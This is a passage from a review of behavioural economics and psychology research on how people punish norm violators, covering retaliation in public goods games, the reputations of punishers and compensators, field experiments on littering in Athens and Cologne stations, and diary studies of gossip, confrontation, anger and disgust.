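The two results can be reconciled because they rest on different comparisons. Dreber and colleagues compared individuals and found that punishers did worse than others in the same game, while Gächter and colleagues compared groups with and without fines. A group can benefit from having punishers even if its second-order free riders earn more than the punishers do.

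Players in the 50-round game also fined anonymously and could not respond to fines within a round. Engelmann and Nikiforakis tested what happens without this protection. At the University of Melbourne, 120 students played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four, where a fee of 1 imposed a fine of 3. Some groups could not fine, and some could fine once a round under changing identification numbers. In the remaining groups, players kept their numbers throughout and could keep fining each other within a round until everyone stopped or ran out of money.

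| Version | Average contribution (of 20) | Earnings in rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|---|
| No fines | 5.2 | 22.7 |
| One anonymous set of fines | 13.5 | 27.7 |
| Open fines with retaliation | 12.6 | 24.3 |

Anonymous fines eventually raised earnings above the level without fines, as they had for Gächter and colleagues. Open fines did not raise earnings significantly. Contributions stayed nearly as high as with anonymous fines, so the groups lost the earnings advantage because they kept fining. Players were also more reluctant to fine free riders when others could retaliate.

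But most of the continued fining occurred in two of the ten groups, whose members were feuding, and the difference in earnings between the two versions with fines was not statistically significant. The experiment gives no evidence that open fines pay in the long run, but it doesn't show that they don't. Contributions also held up far better than in Nikiforakis's earlier experiment or the one in Rennes, so retaliation does not always destroy cooperation, even when it wastes money.

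### What observers think of punishers

People might accept the risk of retaliation if punishing improved their reputation. Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Third-Party Punishment or Compensation*, describe research by Barclay (2006) in which punishers tended to seem more trustworthy, more concerned for the group and more worthy of respect than people who did nothing, but also less nice.

Li and colleagues found the same split among 103 students at Shanghai Dianji University. The students read about someone who kept 8 of 10 yuan and gave 2 to another person. An onlooker with 10 yuan could spend some of it to take the same amount from the selfish player. In a second case, the onlooker could instead spend it to compensate the victim. On scales from 1 to 7, the students rated onlookers who spent 0, 3 or 5 yuan.

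| Amount spent | Niceness, punishing | Niceness, compensating | Trustworthiness, punishing | Trustworthiness, compensating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 yuan | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 3 yuan | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 5 yuan | 2.1 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

The more an onlooker spent on punishing, the more the students trusted that person, but the less nice they considered them. People might therefore prefer a punisher as a business partner but not as a friend. Li and colleagues conclude that punishing and compensating earn equally good reputations when onlookers can't choose between them. This is true on average across all three amounts, but compensators who spent 5 yuan had a significantly better overall reputation than punishers who spent the same amount (21.7 versus 18.6 points out of 28).

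Observers may also reward punishment because they agree with the choice of target. *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking* reports four studies with 10,343 Americans, in which some participants decided whether to sign real online petitions. Democrats could, for example, demand that a university fire a professor over comments the petition called racist, while Republicans could demand that Amazon remove merchandise hostile to the police. Other participants from the same party then decided how much of 50 cents to share with them. They gave signers about 15 percentage points more of the money than non-signers, and strong partisans favoured signers even more.

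Before deciding whether to sign the petition, participants could read articles opposing it, which the studies call "looking". Observers considered people who signed without looking more loyal to the cause, but less fair and less competent. Observers also shared slightly less money with these signers, by 4 percentage points among Democrats and 2 among Republicans. More people signed without looking when others could see only whether they had signed, and more read the opposing articles first when others could also see whether they had looked.

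These studies are good evidence that punishing can improve a reputation, but they don't show that confronting someone does. People who sign a petition never meet the target, and they sign along with thousands of others. They also ask someone else to impose the penalty, which is closer to complaining about the target than to fining them. And because observers belonged to the signer's party, they may have rewarded the signer partly for taking their side.

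It is also unclear how much observers should trust punishers. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (2018) compared people who contribute when others do with people who contribute only under the threat of punishment. Both groups punished low contributors about equally, so punishing a free rider is weak evidence that someone would cooperate without that threat.

Li and colleagues cite work by Gordon and others in which only dominant punishers gained a good reputation, because they could prevent retaliation. If this is right, being seen to punish does the least for the reputations of people who are most at risk of retaliation.

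### Helping the victim instead

An onlooker who wants to seem trustworthy can also help the victim. According to *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation* (2021) by Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman, Jordan, Hoffman and others found in 2016 that people who punish seem more trustworthy, but people who compensate the victim seem even more trustworthy. Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Chavez and Bicchieri in which onlookers tended to punish when they could do nothing else, but to compensate when they could choose.

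Dhaliwal and colleagues compared the reputations of people who punish and people who compensate victims in 24 studies with 21,296 participants. In most of them, participants read about a game in which person A took 50 cents from person B. An onlooker with 10 cents could pay to take 50 cents from A or to give 50 cents to B. Participants thought onlookers who compensated B had better moral character than those who punished A. They also considered compensators more generous, although both had spent the same amount. Even participants who said they would punish A themselves preferred the compensator.

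Participants rated punishers above the midpoint of the scale for moral character, but punishing did less for an onlooker's reputation than compensating. People expected this difference. Compensators scored lower on tests of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, so the preference for them has some basis in fact.

Most of these games were hypothetical, with no real money at stake. But Dhaliwal and colleagues found the same preference in stories about theft, domestic violence and injustice at work, and when participants recalled incidents from their own lives. They also cite earlier work suggesting that people want compensation for minor or accidental harms and punishment for serious, intentional ones, so an audience may not always favour the compensator.

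Some studies suggest that punishers can fare worse than people who don't intervene. In an experiment by Ozono and Watabe, which Li and colleagues summarize, people preferred both compensators and non-interveners to punishers as partners. Onlookers seem aware of this risk, as Li and colleagues report that those who could choose freely preferred to punish in secret and compensate openly. They also cite Rockenbach and Milinski (2011), who found that some punishers paid to hide what they had done.

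Hidden punishment is a problem for the idea that people punish mainly to look good. It fits better with the idea that they want to penalize the offender but expect others to dislike them for it. Compensating a victim isn't indirect punishment, since it leaves the offender no worse off, so a preference for compensators over punishers doesn't show that observers also prefer people who refuse to help offenders or who gossip about them.

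### Doubts about a punisher's motives

Observers also care about why someone punishes. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, let one player keep 20 dollars or split it equally with a second player. A third player could then take 5 or 10 dollars from the first. In some versions, the first player knew that the third would get a bonus for taking the money.

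In the first experiment, with 950 participants, about 58 percent shared when there was no punisher and 59 percent when the punisher was unpaid, but only 49 percent when the punisher was paid. In a second experiment, paid punishers penalized 72 percent of selfish players and 23 percent of players who had shared, compared with 51 percent and 8 percent for unpaid punishers. Sharing had already fallen before anyone experienced a penalty, so players were responding to what they expected of a paid punisher.

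Experience did not fully restore players' trust in paid punishers. In a third experiment, the computer always penalized selfishness and never sharing, so players ended with 10 dollars whatever they did. They gradually shared more, but those with a paid punisher never caught up with the others. Sharing recovered when the rules prevented punishers from penalizing anyone who had shared, which suggests people had worried about unjust penalties. Alam and Rai also think that payment made selfishness seem more acceptable, but the rule change can't separate the two explanations because it both removed the danger of unjust penalties and made the purpose of the penalties clear.

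Players who stood to benefit from sharing did not foresee any of this. Of the 399 who were given a choice, 42.5 percent chose a paid punisher, 33 percent chose no punisher, and 24.5 percent chose an unpaid one. Choosing a paid punisher reduced their expected earnings from about $5.90 to $4.87.

These findings suggest that refusing help has a weakness, because observers can mistake it for thrift. People who want others to know they object to a violation may do better to impose an open and costly sanction than to quietly refuse help.

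### Which sanction these results favour

The experiments on retaliation suggest that people will avoid direct punishment when the violator can identify them and hit back, especially if a feud could follow. This is a reason to prefer indirect punishment only where it is harder to trace or less provocative than a fine. Refusing to help may have neither advantage if the violator knows who refused. Dreber and colleagues' results give a different reason to withdraw cooperation, which earned players more than punishing did even before any retaliation, at least when they played in pairs.

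Results from the long games predict the opposite for stable groups whose members can punish anonymously. In these groups, the gains from fines eventually cover their cost, so people have a reason to keep the threat of fines available even if they would rather not carry it out.

Concern for reputation should encourage open punishment when the audience shares the punisher's view of the offence and the only alternative is to do nothing, but discourage it when the audience values niceness or doubts the punisher's motives. To test whether this concern leads people to prefer indirect punishment, researchers would need to have observers judge someone who confronted a violator against someone who refused to help the same violator or warned others about them. None of these experiments made that comparison.

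## Field experiments with strangers in public places

Participants in laboratory experiments know that researchers are watching them, and the most they can lose is the money they earned in the game. Economists have therefore staged norm violations in subway and railway stations, in front of passengers who didn't know they were in an experiment.

### Confrontations in the Athens subway

In *Norm enforcement in the city*, Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012) staged 300 violations in the main subway station in Athens. In half of them, an experimenter dropped a crumpled sheet of paper or an empty water bottle a few metres ahead of a passenger. In the other half, an experimenter stood on the left side of an escalator, which passengers normally keep free for people who want to walk, and blocked the person behind for about eight seconds. The experimenter ignored the first request to move, and only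 passengers who then insisted counted as confronting the violator.

Passengers confronted the violator in 35 of the 300 cases, or 11.7 percent. They confronted 19.3 percent of the people who blocked the escalator but only 4 percent of the litterers. Another eight passengers asked someone on the escalator to move but gave up when they got no reply. In public goods games other researchers had run in Athens, 88.6 percent of players fined somebody at least once. Those players had several rounds to do so, while each passenger had one chance, but the gap is still very large.

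Passengers confronted surprisingly few litterers, given that litter annoys people more than a blocked escalator does. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis described one of the two violations to each of 150 other passengers. Ninety-one percent of those asked about litter said it would bother them "quite a lot" or "a lot", compared with 45 percent of those asked about the escalator. Many said they would still not confront the violator. Among these people, 72 percent of those asked about litter and 45 percent of those asked about the escalator gave fear of retaliation as a reason.

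Balafoutas and Nikiforakis suggest that passengers expect more trouble from litterers because everyone knows the norm against littering. A person who litters in public probably doesn't care what others think, while someone who stands on the left may not know the local custom. The survey supports this explanation, since 89 percent of respondents thought that most or all passengers knew the norm against littering, but only 33 percent thought the same of the escalator norm.

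Passengers on the escalator may also have spoken up to get past. Of the 23 who explained themselves afterwards, 17 said they had wanted to uphold the norm, and five said only that they were in a hurry. But a passenger stuck behind someone has to speak up or wait, unlike one who sees litter and can walk on. Asking someone to move also sounds less like a rebuke than asking them to pick up litter, so it may be less likely to provoke an angry reply.

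Passengers confronted 10 of 100 men who were 1.90 metres tall, 12 of 100 men who were 1.70 metres tall and 13 of 100 women of that height. These differences could easily be due to chance, though passengers should have confronted tall men less often if they were mainly afraid of violence. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis think that even a short violator may seem too dangerous to confront. They mention a pensioner in Munich who was severely beaten after asking two teenagers to stop smoking in a subway station. Male passengers were about twice as likely as female passengers to confront a violator (16 versus 8 percent).

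People's answers about their own behaviour may be unreliable. Nineteen percent of those asked about litter said they would confront the litterer, almost five times the share who did. The experimenters also never needed help, so passengers had no chance to punish them by refusing it. Some of those who said nothing might otherwise have refused to help.

### Litter and dropped books in Cologne

Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2014), in *Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field*, gave passengers that chance. They hired drama students to act out four scenes in Cologne's two busiest railway stations. The data set they archived lists 447 cases. The table combines NYU Abu Dhabi's description of the scenes with the results in *How do we punish norm violators?*, the University of Cologne's account of the experiment.

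| What the actor did in front of a passenger | Passengers who helped | Passengers who confronted the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped some books | 39.7% | – |
| Threw a paper cup on the platform | – | 17.0% |
| Threw a cup on the platform, then dropped some books | 18.6% | 6.8% |
| Reprimanded another actor for littering, then dropped some books | No more than in the first scene | – |

Passengers helped litterers less than half as often as they helped people who had not littered. They were also much less likely to confront litterers who then dropped their books than litterers who did not. Balafoutas and colleagues conclude that the opportunity to punish indirectly crowds out direct punishment.

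The scene with the reprimand tested whether people gain anything by confronting a violator. Some theories predict that onlookers reward people brave enough to intervene, but passengers were no more likely to pick up that person's books than anyone else's. In the laboratory, observers considered punishers more trustworthy but less nice than people who did nothing, and these two impressions may have cancelled out on the platform. Picking up books is also a rough measure of esteem, because a passenger may admire a person without helping. Three in five passengers did not help even someone who had only dropped some books.

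### How many refusals replaced a confrontation

An estimated 21 out of 100 passengers withheld help because the person had littered. About 40 would have helped someone who had not littered, but only 19 helped a litterer, so slightly more than half of the expected helpers withheld help. This estimate assumes that seeing someone litter made nobody more willing to help.

When the litterer dropped books and passengers could refuse to help, confrontations fell from 17 to 7 per 100 passengers. Even if the 10 who no longer confronted the litterer all refused help instead, at least 11 of the 21 refusals did not replace a confrontation. Between 21 and 28 passengers in 100 confronted the litterer, refused help, or both, depending on how many did both, compared with 17 who punished when they could only confront. The dropped books therefore increased the number of people who punished the litterer but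 reduced the number who told the litterer what was wrong.

Litterers could learn very little from being refused help by strangers on a platform. About 81 percent of passengers ignored a litterer's fallen books, but about 60 percent ignored those of someone who had done nothing wrong, so a litterer who got no help would have had little reason to connect this with the cup. Refusals may still matter where people know each other and can notice that someone has stopped helping them.

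### Differences between men and women

Passengers in Cologne were nearly five times as likely to reprimand women for littering as men, according to NYU Abu Dhabi. They more often punished men by refusing to help. When the litterer dropped no books, 15 of the 57 passengers who saw a woman litter (26 percent) confronted her, compared with 17 percent for men and women together. In *How do we punish norm violators?*, Balafoutas suggests that people may find it easier to confront a woman because they think the situation is less likely to escalate.

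This is some of the best field evidence for fear of retaliation, because it is based on what passengers did instead of what they said they would do. Fear of retaliation also fits the pattern across both sanctions, since a passenger who is afraid to scold a man can still safely choose not to help him pick up his books.

But people may also criticize women more freely for reasons other than safety, for example because they expect women to be tidier. In Athens, by contrast, passengers confronted men and women about equally often. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis point out that chivalry may make people reluctant to rebuke a woman, which could have offset any difference in fear. But passengers in Athens confronted only six litterers in total, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether people treat male and female litterers differently.

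### Small and large violations

In the laboratory, people usually impose larger fines for worse violations. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* reports an experiment that the same three economists ran at the Cologne stations in May 2015 to test whether passengers would also punish worse violations more severely. An actor, always a woman, threw either an empty coffee cup or a large paper bag containing the same kind of cup and other rubbish in front of a passenger who was standing alone. In half of the cases, she then reached into her shoulder bag and let some books fall out.

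| Violation | Passengers | Confronted the actor | Helped her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, no books | 102 | 18.6% | – |
| Bag, no books | 100 | 21.0% | – |
| Cup, then books | 100 | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Bag, then books | 102 | 7.8% | 11.8% |

The crowding out reappeared, with passengers confronting 19.8 percent of the litterers who dropped no books and 9.4 percent of those who did (p = 0.003). They helped only about 12 percent of the litterers who dropped books, compared with a helping rate of 42.9 percent without a violation in the earlier experiment. The 42.9 percent figure is higher than the 39.7 percent in the first table, probably because it includes only the scenes with female actors.

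By this comparison, about seven in ten of the people expected to help withheld help in 2015, compared with about half in 2014. However, the 2015 experiment had no scene in which someone dropped books without littering, so the comparison relies on people the researchers observed in an earlier year. Differences between the actors or the passengers could have affected the result.

Neither sanction increased with the size of the litter. Passengers confronted 14.9 percent of the actors who threw a cup and 14.4 percent of those who threw a bag. Two assistants rated the 59 reprimands as low, medium or high in intensity, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the two violations.

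The experiment was large enough to detect an increase like the one in Fehr and Gächter's laboratory experiment, where players spent more than twice as much on punishing large violations as small ones, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in confrontations runs from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 6. A rise of 6 points would mean that people confront violators about 40 percent more often when the violation is large.

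### Why punishment did not increase

In one survey, the economists asked 510 other people at the stations about either the cup or the bag. Those asked about the bag were significantly more bothered. Among people who would not confront the litterer, the most common reason was fear of retaliation, which 53.7 percent gave for the cup and 67 percent for the bag (p = 0.049).

People may therefore have been angrier about the bag but also more afraid of the person who threw it. If the two roughly offset each other, confrontations would stay about as common. This fits the Athens survey, in which people feared litterers more than people who blocked an escalator. In most laboratory games, by contrast, punishing a serious offender is no more dangerous than punishing a mild one.

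The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but not strong. The difference in fear only just reached statistical significance, and it comes from people who were imagining what they would do. Dropping the bag may also not have been much worse than dropping the cup. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* compares the 11.7 percent rise in annoyance with a 15 percent rise in anger between small and large violations in Fehr and Gächter's 2002 study. But these percentages depend on where a scale starts, and the Cologne scale ran from 0 to 3 while Fehr and Gächter's ran from 1 to 7. As a share of the whole scale, the rises were about 8 percent and 12 percent. A stronger test would use a violation that people consider several times worse than dropping a cup, although staging one safely would be hard.

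Fear of retaliation can't explain why passengers refused help equally often after both violations. Passengers who were too afraid to confront the woman who threw the bag could still have safely punished her by refusing to pick up her books. No survey respondent gave fear of retaliation as a reason for helping a litterer.

The survey answers suggest that even a small violation is enough for most people to refuse help. Some respondents said they would withhold help to punish a litterer no matter how small the violation, and others said they would help either litterer because it was the right thing to do. In a second survey, 324 people compared the two violations directly. Among those who said the bag would bother them more, 74.6 percent would refuse to help either litterer, 21.8 percent would help both, and very few would help only one.

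Passengers also had only two options, to pick up the books or leave them, so they couldn't respond more strongly to a larger piece of litter. Only 13 percent helped the woman who had thrown a cup, so the helping rate had little room to fall after a larger violation. Refusals might increase with severity if the violator needed several favours, or a favour that people would normally find hard to refuse.

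Punishment that doesn't increase with the severity of a violation does little to discourage worse violations. Someone who has already decided to drop a cup risks no more by dropping a whole bag. The economists see this as a reason large societies need formal institutions, such as courts and police, which can punish worse offences more heavily without leaving an individual to face retaliation. The experiment supports this argument for minor violations between strangers, but it did not test responses to serious ones. Molho and colleagues mention that bystanders often fail to intervene against severe offences, which would be consistent with people fearing worse offenders more.

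### Whether passengers refused help to punish

Passengers may leave a litterer's books on the ground because they dislike her or don't want to get involved. In another experiment, 7,142 commuters at 29 German railway stations saw a woman spill oranges from her bag, according to Inverse. *Train station experiment reveals one way to counteract bias against Muslims* (Khan, 2019) reports that people were less likely to help the woman if she appeared to be Muslim. They helped a woman who appeared to be Muslim more often if she showed that she shared their social values.

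These commuters helped women less when the women appeared to be Muslim, even though that violates no norm. Littering could also reduce help if passengers take it as a sign that the litterer doesn't share their values.

The drop in confrontations is harder to explain by dislike, because a passenger who dislikes a litterer has no obvious reason to drop a planned reprimand when the litterer needs help. But if passengers see refusing to help as a way to punish, the chance to refuse makes a reprimand less necessary. More direct evidence comes from the surveys, in which some people said they would withhold help to punish. *What Motivates Direct and Indirect Punishment?* reports that people who expressed stronger deterrence motives tended to punish more, both directly and indirectly. But changing the information relevant to deterrence did not affect punishment, so it is uncertain whether a wish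 to deter causes people to punish.

The drop in confrontations may also have a simpler explanation. In the 2015 experiment, the books fell about 10 to 15 seconds after the litter, so passengers who were still deciding whether to say something may have lost their chance. The accident may also have distracted passengers, made them feel sorry for the litterer or satisfied them that she had already had some bad luck. These explanations are inferred from the design, and the experiment did not measure them. If they are correct, confrontations would have dropped even if passengers did not want to punish the litterer by refusing help.

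Researchers could test this by having the litterer's phone ring when the books would otherwise have fallen. A ringing phone would interrupt the passenger without giving them a chance to refuse help. If it reduced confrontations as much as the falling books did, the Cologne results would be poor evidence of crowding out. Another version could let the books fall but have a second actor pick them up immediately, which would show whether the accident itself made passengers more lenient.

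It would also help to know how long people usually wait before they reprimand someone. Przepiorka and Berger measured this in *The Sanctioning Dilemma*. An actor played music on a mobile phone in an open-plan train car where passengers are supposed to be quiet, and the researchers recorded how long it took for somebody to object, if anyone did. The same measurement on a platform could show whether most reprimands come before or after the first 10 seconds. Littering takes only a moment, though, whereas music continues to disturb passengers, so they may wait longer before objecting to music.

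### Other passengers and other places

In the 2015 experiment, the economists chose passengers who were standing alone so that nobody could leave the confrontation to someone else. This removes second-order free riding, but it also makes the situation unlike a crowded platform. *The bystander effect and social control behavior* (Chekroun and Brauer, 2002) had already reported three field studies on how the number of onlookers affects people's willingness to show disapproval. Other passengers could make a confrontation less likely because each expects somebody else to speak, or more likely because they offer protection if the violator becomes aggressive, and the Cologne experiment can't distinguish these effects.

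Berger and Hevenstone (2016), in *Norm enforcement in the city revisited*, found that people outside Cologne also preferred subtle forms of enforcement to direct punishment. Their field experiment covered Switzerland and New York, and people enforced the norm more often in Switzerland. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, the Zurich part of the research measured direct action but not subtle disapproval, so the evidence for the preference must come from elsewhere in the study.

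This finding supports the idea that people avoid open confrontation, but it does not replicate the crowding out found in Cologne. A disapproving look is a mild form of direct punishment because the violator can see who disapproves. It is less likely than a reprimand to start an argument, but it does not involve withholding help. Berger and Hevenstone's results therefore suggest that people choose among degrees of direct punishment as well as between confronting someone and refusing to help.

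Berger and Hevenstone also found that people enforced the norm less often in places that were already littered. They suggest that disorder encourages further violations and makes people less willing to object to them. This limits how far the Cologne and Athens results apply elsewhere. The subway stations in Athens were noticeably free of litter, and people in a dirtier place might have confronted even fewer litterers. They might also have been more willing to help a litterer if they no longer considered littering much of a violation.

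Other field experiments have examined whether the violator's background matters. Winter and Zhang (2018), in *Social norm enforcement in ethnically diverse communities*, tested whether people in diverse communities have difficulty enforcing norms across ethnic lines. *Double standards in facilitating norm violations* describes a Dutch experiment in which actors approach travellers at station check-in gates and try to travel without paying. The travellers can enforce the norm or help the actor break it, and the study tests whether their response depends on the actor's ethnic group. Refusing to help is harder to interpret as punishment in this setting, because anyone who helps a fare dodger takes part in the violation, and some travellers may refuse only to avoid doing wrong themselves. Passengers in Cologne, by contrast, could pick up a litterer's books without breaking any norm.

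## Diary and vignette studies of everyday violations

The passengers in Athens and Cologne met strangers they would probably never see again. Many everyday violations come from colleagues, friends and relatives, whom people can't easily avoid and may not want to lose. Such violations are hard to stage, so psychologists have asked people to record them in diaries or to imagine them from short descriptions called vignettes.

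### Two weeks of violations in the Netherlands

In the summer of 2018, Molho and colleagues sent 257 Dutch adults a short survey at seven every evening for two weeks, asking whether anyone had wronged them that day and whether they had seen or heard of someone wronging another person. Participants could report anything they considered immoral, unacceptable or improper, from a friend's lie to a fight in the street. If there were several violations of one kind, they reported the most important.

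Participants completed 2,888 surveys and reported at least one violation in 1,236 of them. The article's abstract gives a total of 1,507 violations, but its methods section gives 1,468. Of those 1,468, 901 affected the participant and 567 affected somebody else. Participants said whether they had confronted the offender, told someone else about the behaviour in the offender's absence, or avoided the offender, and they could report more than one of these. One to two weeks later, they answered the same questions about what they had done in the days after the violation.

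| Reports | Gossip | Confrontation | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All daily reports | 44.1% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| Participant was present | 45.9% | 42.6% | 37.4% |
| Follow-up after 7–14 days | 45.4% | 24.9% | 27.9% |

Participants gossiped more often than they confronted offenders (first row), but this may reflect opportunity more than preference. They were absent from about a third of the violations, so they could not have confronted the offender on the spot. When they were present, they gossiped and confronted about equally often (p = 0.658). If the daily reports contain the same share of violations seen in person, they confronted the offender in only about 21 percent of the cases they did not witness and gossiped in about 41 percent, so most of the overall gap comes from violations they only heard about.

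This weakens the claim that people generally prefer indirect punishment. Some people gossip because the offender isn't there, not because they have decided against a confrontation. Someone can also scold a colleague and later complain about him to others. The published figures don't include how often participants did both, so they can't show whether gossip replaced confrontation, as refusals to help seem to have done in Cologne.

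Other parts of the data fit the preference for indirect punishment better. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their urges to gossip (2.82) and to exclude the offender (2.79) as stronger than their urges to argue (2.45) or to intervene physically (2.13). According to *In daily life, not all punishments are created equal*, a post about the diary study, both gossip and avoidance were more common than confrontation when the offender was a stranger. Confrontation was much rarer when the victim was a stranger too, the situation most like the littering experiments.

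The diaries probably overstate how often people punish. Participants counted as gossiping if they told anyone about the behaviour, even if they meant no harm. Molho and colleagues acknowledge that their definition includes acts that may not have hurt the offender, and that keeping a diary may have made participants notice more violations and intervene more often.

In the follow-ups, participants still reported gossip in about 45 percent of cases, but confrontation in only 25 percent. This makes sense if people mostly confront an offender at once or not at all, but can keep talking about the offence for days. However, only 72 percent of participants answered the first follow-up and 40 percent the second, partly because a technical fault kept 55 people from receiving it.

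### When people confront the offender

People may confront an offender because they would benefit if that person behaved better, and may gossip or stay away because they fear retaliation. Molho and colleagues tested both ideas by examining which circumstances went with each response. For ratings such as the severity of the offence, they compared reports from the same participant, so differences between outspoken and timid people can't explain those results. But these are still correlations between self-reports, so they can't show what caused a confrontation.

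Being the victim made the largest difference. The odds that participants confronted the offender were about 2.9 times as high when the violation affected them as when it affected somebody else. Tripling the odds would raise a 25 percent chance to 50 percent. Victims and observers reported similar urges to punish, so they differed mainly in whether they acted.

This fits the idea that direct punishment is useful for changing the offender's behaviour, since victims gain most if it stops. It also matches the Miami experiment, in which victims fined more often than witnesses did. Fear of retaliation doesn't obviously predict it, because an offender can retaliate against a victim as easily as against an observer. But people are probably present more often when someone wrongs them than when someone wrongs another person, and the main models control for gender but not for presence. Victims may also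 feel more entitled to complain.

The table shows how the odds of each response changed with a one-unit increase in three other ratings. The units differ, so the rows can't be compared with each other.

| One-unit increase in | Confrontation | Gossip | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the participant valued the offender | +17% | −9% | −13% |
| The participant's power over the situation | +62% | −16% | −15% |
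| How morally wrong the violation was | −14% | +26% | +28% |

Participants indicated how much they valued the offender by stating how much money, up to 10 euros, they would give up so that the offender could receive 10. They felt less like punishing people they valued but confronted them more often. They may have done so to repair the relationship, much as the students in Krasnow and colleagues' experiment fined partners and then kept cooperating with them. This again fits the idea that people benefit from changing how an offender behaves.

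The pattern could also fit retaliation risk, since Molho and colleagues point out that people are more certain about how someone close to them will react. There are practical reasons too. People find it hard to avoid someone they live with, and they have more chances to talk to those they see every day.

Differences in power provide the most direct test of whether the risk of retaliation affects how people respond. Participants with less power confronted the offender less and gossiped and avoided the offender more, as expected if they feared retaliation. But the survey measured power with a single question about who had the most influence on what happened, and participants answered it after they had responded to the violation. Someone who confronts a queue-jumper and sends him to the back has influenced what happened, so confrontation may have raised the power ratings, rather than power making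 people more likely to confront.

A better measure would be the offender's role, which does not depend on how the incident turned out. The survey recorded whether the offender was a supervisor, co-worker, friend or stranger, so researchers could compare how often people confront supervisors and co-workers for similar offences. Powerful people may also confront others for reasons unrelated to safety. Molho and colleagues suggest that some may punish to increase their advantage over subordinates.

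The results for severity are also consistent with the idea that people avoid confrontation because the offender might retaliate. Participants gossiped more about worse violations and avoided the offender more, but were somewhat less likely to confront them (p = 0.034). Passengers in Cologne confronted people about equally often for small and large pieces of litter. If people punished only in proportion to the offence, confrontations should have increased with severity too.

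Participants felt a stronger urge to confront offenders when the violation was more serious, even though they did so less often. For each additional point of wrongness on a five-point scale, their urge to argue with the offender rose by about 0.37 points and their urge to intervene physically by about 0.38. This is what one would expect if fear held them back. However, people may learn of serious offences more often from others than from seeing them, which would give them less opportunity to confront the offender. Analyzing severity using only violations participants saw in person would help to separate these explanations.

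### Anger and disgust

Fear and expected benefits may influence people through emotions, without conscious calculation. Psychologists disagree about whether different emotions lead to different punishments. Some think that people who say an offence disgusts them just mean that they are very angry. Others think that anger prepares people for a risky confrontation that may make the offender treat them better, while disgust leads them to keep their distance and turn others against the offender.

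*Disgust and Anger Relate to Different Aggressive Responses to Moral Violations* (Molho, Tybur and Güler, 2017) tested the second view in four studies. If that view is right, people should feel more anger when they are the victim and more disgust when someone else is. Anger should go with a wish to insult or hit the offender, and disgust with a wish to exclude the offender or spread negative information about them.

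In the first study, 201 Americans read about offences such as the theft of a bank card. Half read that the card was their own, and half that it belonged to someone else. They then rated how well photographs of angry and disgusted faces matched their feelings. Using faces avoids the problem that people use the words "anger" and "disgust" loosely. Anger was about a third of a standard deviation lower when the victim was someone else. Disgust was a quarter of a standard deviation higher, but not significantly so (p = 0.077).

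The second study used reports of 521 real immoral acts that people in the United States and Canada had suffered or witnessed. Victims felt slightly more anger than disgust, and witnesses more disgust than anger. But both emotions were stronger in victims, which contradicts the prediction that disgust is higher when someone else is the victim. Participants rated these emotions in words, and the two ratings were closely correlated (r = 0.64), so the effects of anger and disgust are hard to separate.

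The other two studies asked people how they would respond. In the third, 819 participants each read one of 20 scenarios in which a man wronged another person. Of anger and disgust, only anger predicted a wish to confront him, and only disgust predicted a wish to gossip about him or exclude him. The links were weak. On seven-point scales, someone with the highest disgust rating would score only about 0.7 points higher on indirect aggression than someone with the lowest. The corresponding difference for anger and direct aggression is about 0.4 points.

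In the fourth study, 347 people imagined a party at which a man flicks his cigarette onto a pile of jackets and badly damages the one on top. They were much more willing to confront him if the jacket was theirs, but ownership made little difference to their willingness to punish him indirectly. In a model that controlled for aggressive temperament and sensitivity to disgust, owning the jacket raised willingness to confront him by 0.58 points, and anger accounted for only about 0.03 of that. Victims may therefore be more willing to confront an offender mainly for reasons other than anger, even if they are also angrier.

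Tybur, Molho and colleagues, in *Disgust, Anger, and Aggression* (2020), repeated the jacket study with 233 people at a Dutch university. Most came to the laboratory twice, a week apart, and imagined damage to their own jacket once and to someone else's once. They were angrier when the jacket was their own (6.12 versus 5.72 on a seven-point scale) and more disgusted when it was someone else's (5.26 versus 4.83). Anger again predicted only direct aggression, while disgust predicted only indirect aggression.

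However, people did not favour indirect aggression more in the session where they felt more disgust. Those who were generally more disgusted were also more inclined to gossip and exclude, but this could reflect a difference in personality instead of an effect of disgust. By contrast, people who became angrier from one session to the other also became more willing to confront the man. Tybur and colleagues advise caution about this result because they had not preregistered the analysis and had measured each person's responses only twice.

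They also measured grip strength and upper-arm size, expecting stronger people to respond with more anger because they have less to fear from a fight. Strength was unrelated to anger and to willingness to confront the man. Neither this result nor the finding that passengers in Athens confronted tall men about as often as shorter people supports the idea that people weigh their chances in a physical fight. But the participants only imagined the confrontation, so they had no opponent to fear.

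The diary results supported the theory for disgust but not for anger. When participants felt more disgust than usual, the odds of gossip relative to confrontation rose by 32 percent, and the odds of avoidance by 20 percent. Tybur and colleagues did not find this within-person link for disgust. Anger was associated with more punishment of every kind, but not with confrontation in particular, although that specific link was reliable in the jacket studies.

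Andersson, Vartanova and colleagues (2024), in *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures*, analysed answers from 17,774 people in 56 societies about fairly mild violations. People who felt anger or disgust were more likely to approve of confrontation and ostracism and, to a smaller extent, gossip. Anger predicted approval of confrontation better than any other emotion. The survey measured what people considered appropriate rather than what they did, but the results suggest that disgust can also accompany support for confrontation.

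The evidence suggests that anger and disgust are different emotions, but neither reliably predicts which punishment someone will choose. Neither the risk of retaliation nor the benefit of changing the offender explains the results on its own. Disgust could be a response to a dangerous offender, or it could lead people to keep their distance even when they have nothing to fear.

### Severity and deterrence in imagined offences

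Some people punish to change an offender's behaviour (deterrence), while others may punish because they think the offender deserves it (retribution). Molho, Twardawski and Fan tried to separate these motives using vignettes in *What Motivates Direct and Indirect Punishment?* (2022). The final sample of 308 British adults read about an offence at a party. The vignettes varied whether the offence caused severe or slight damage and whether many or few other guests could observe the punishment.

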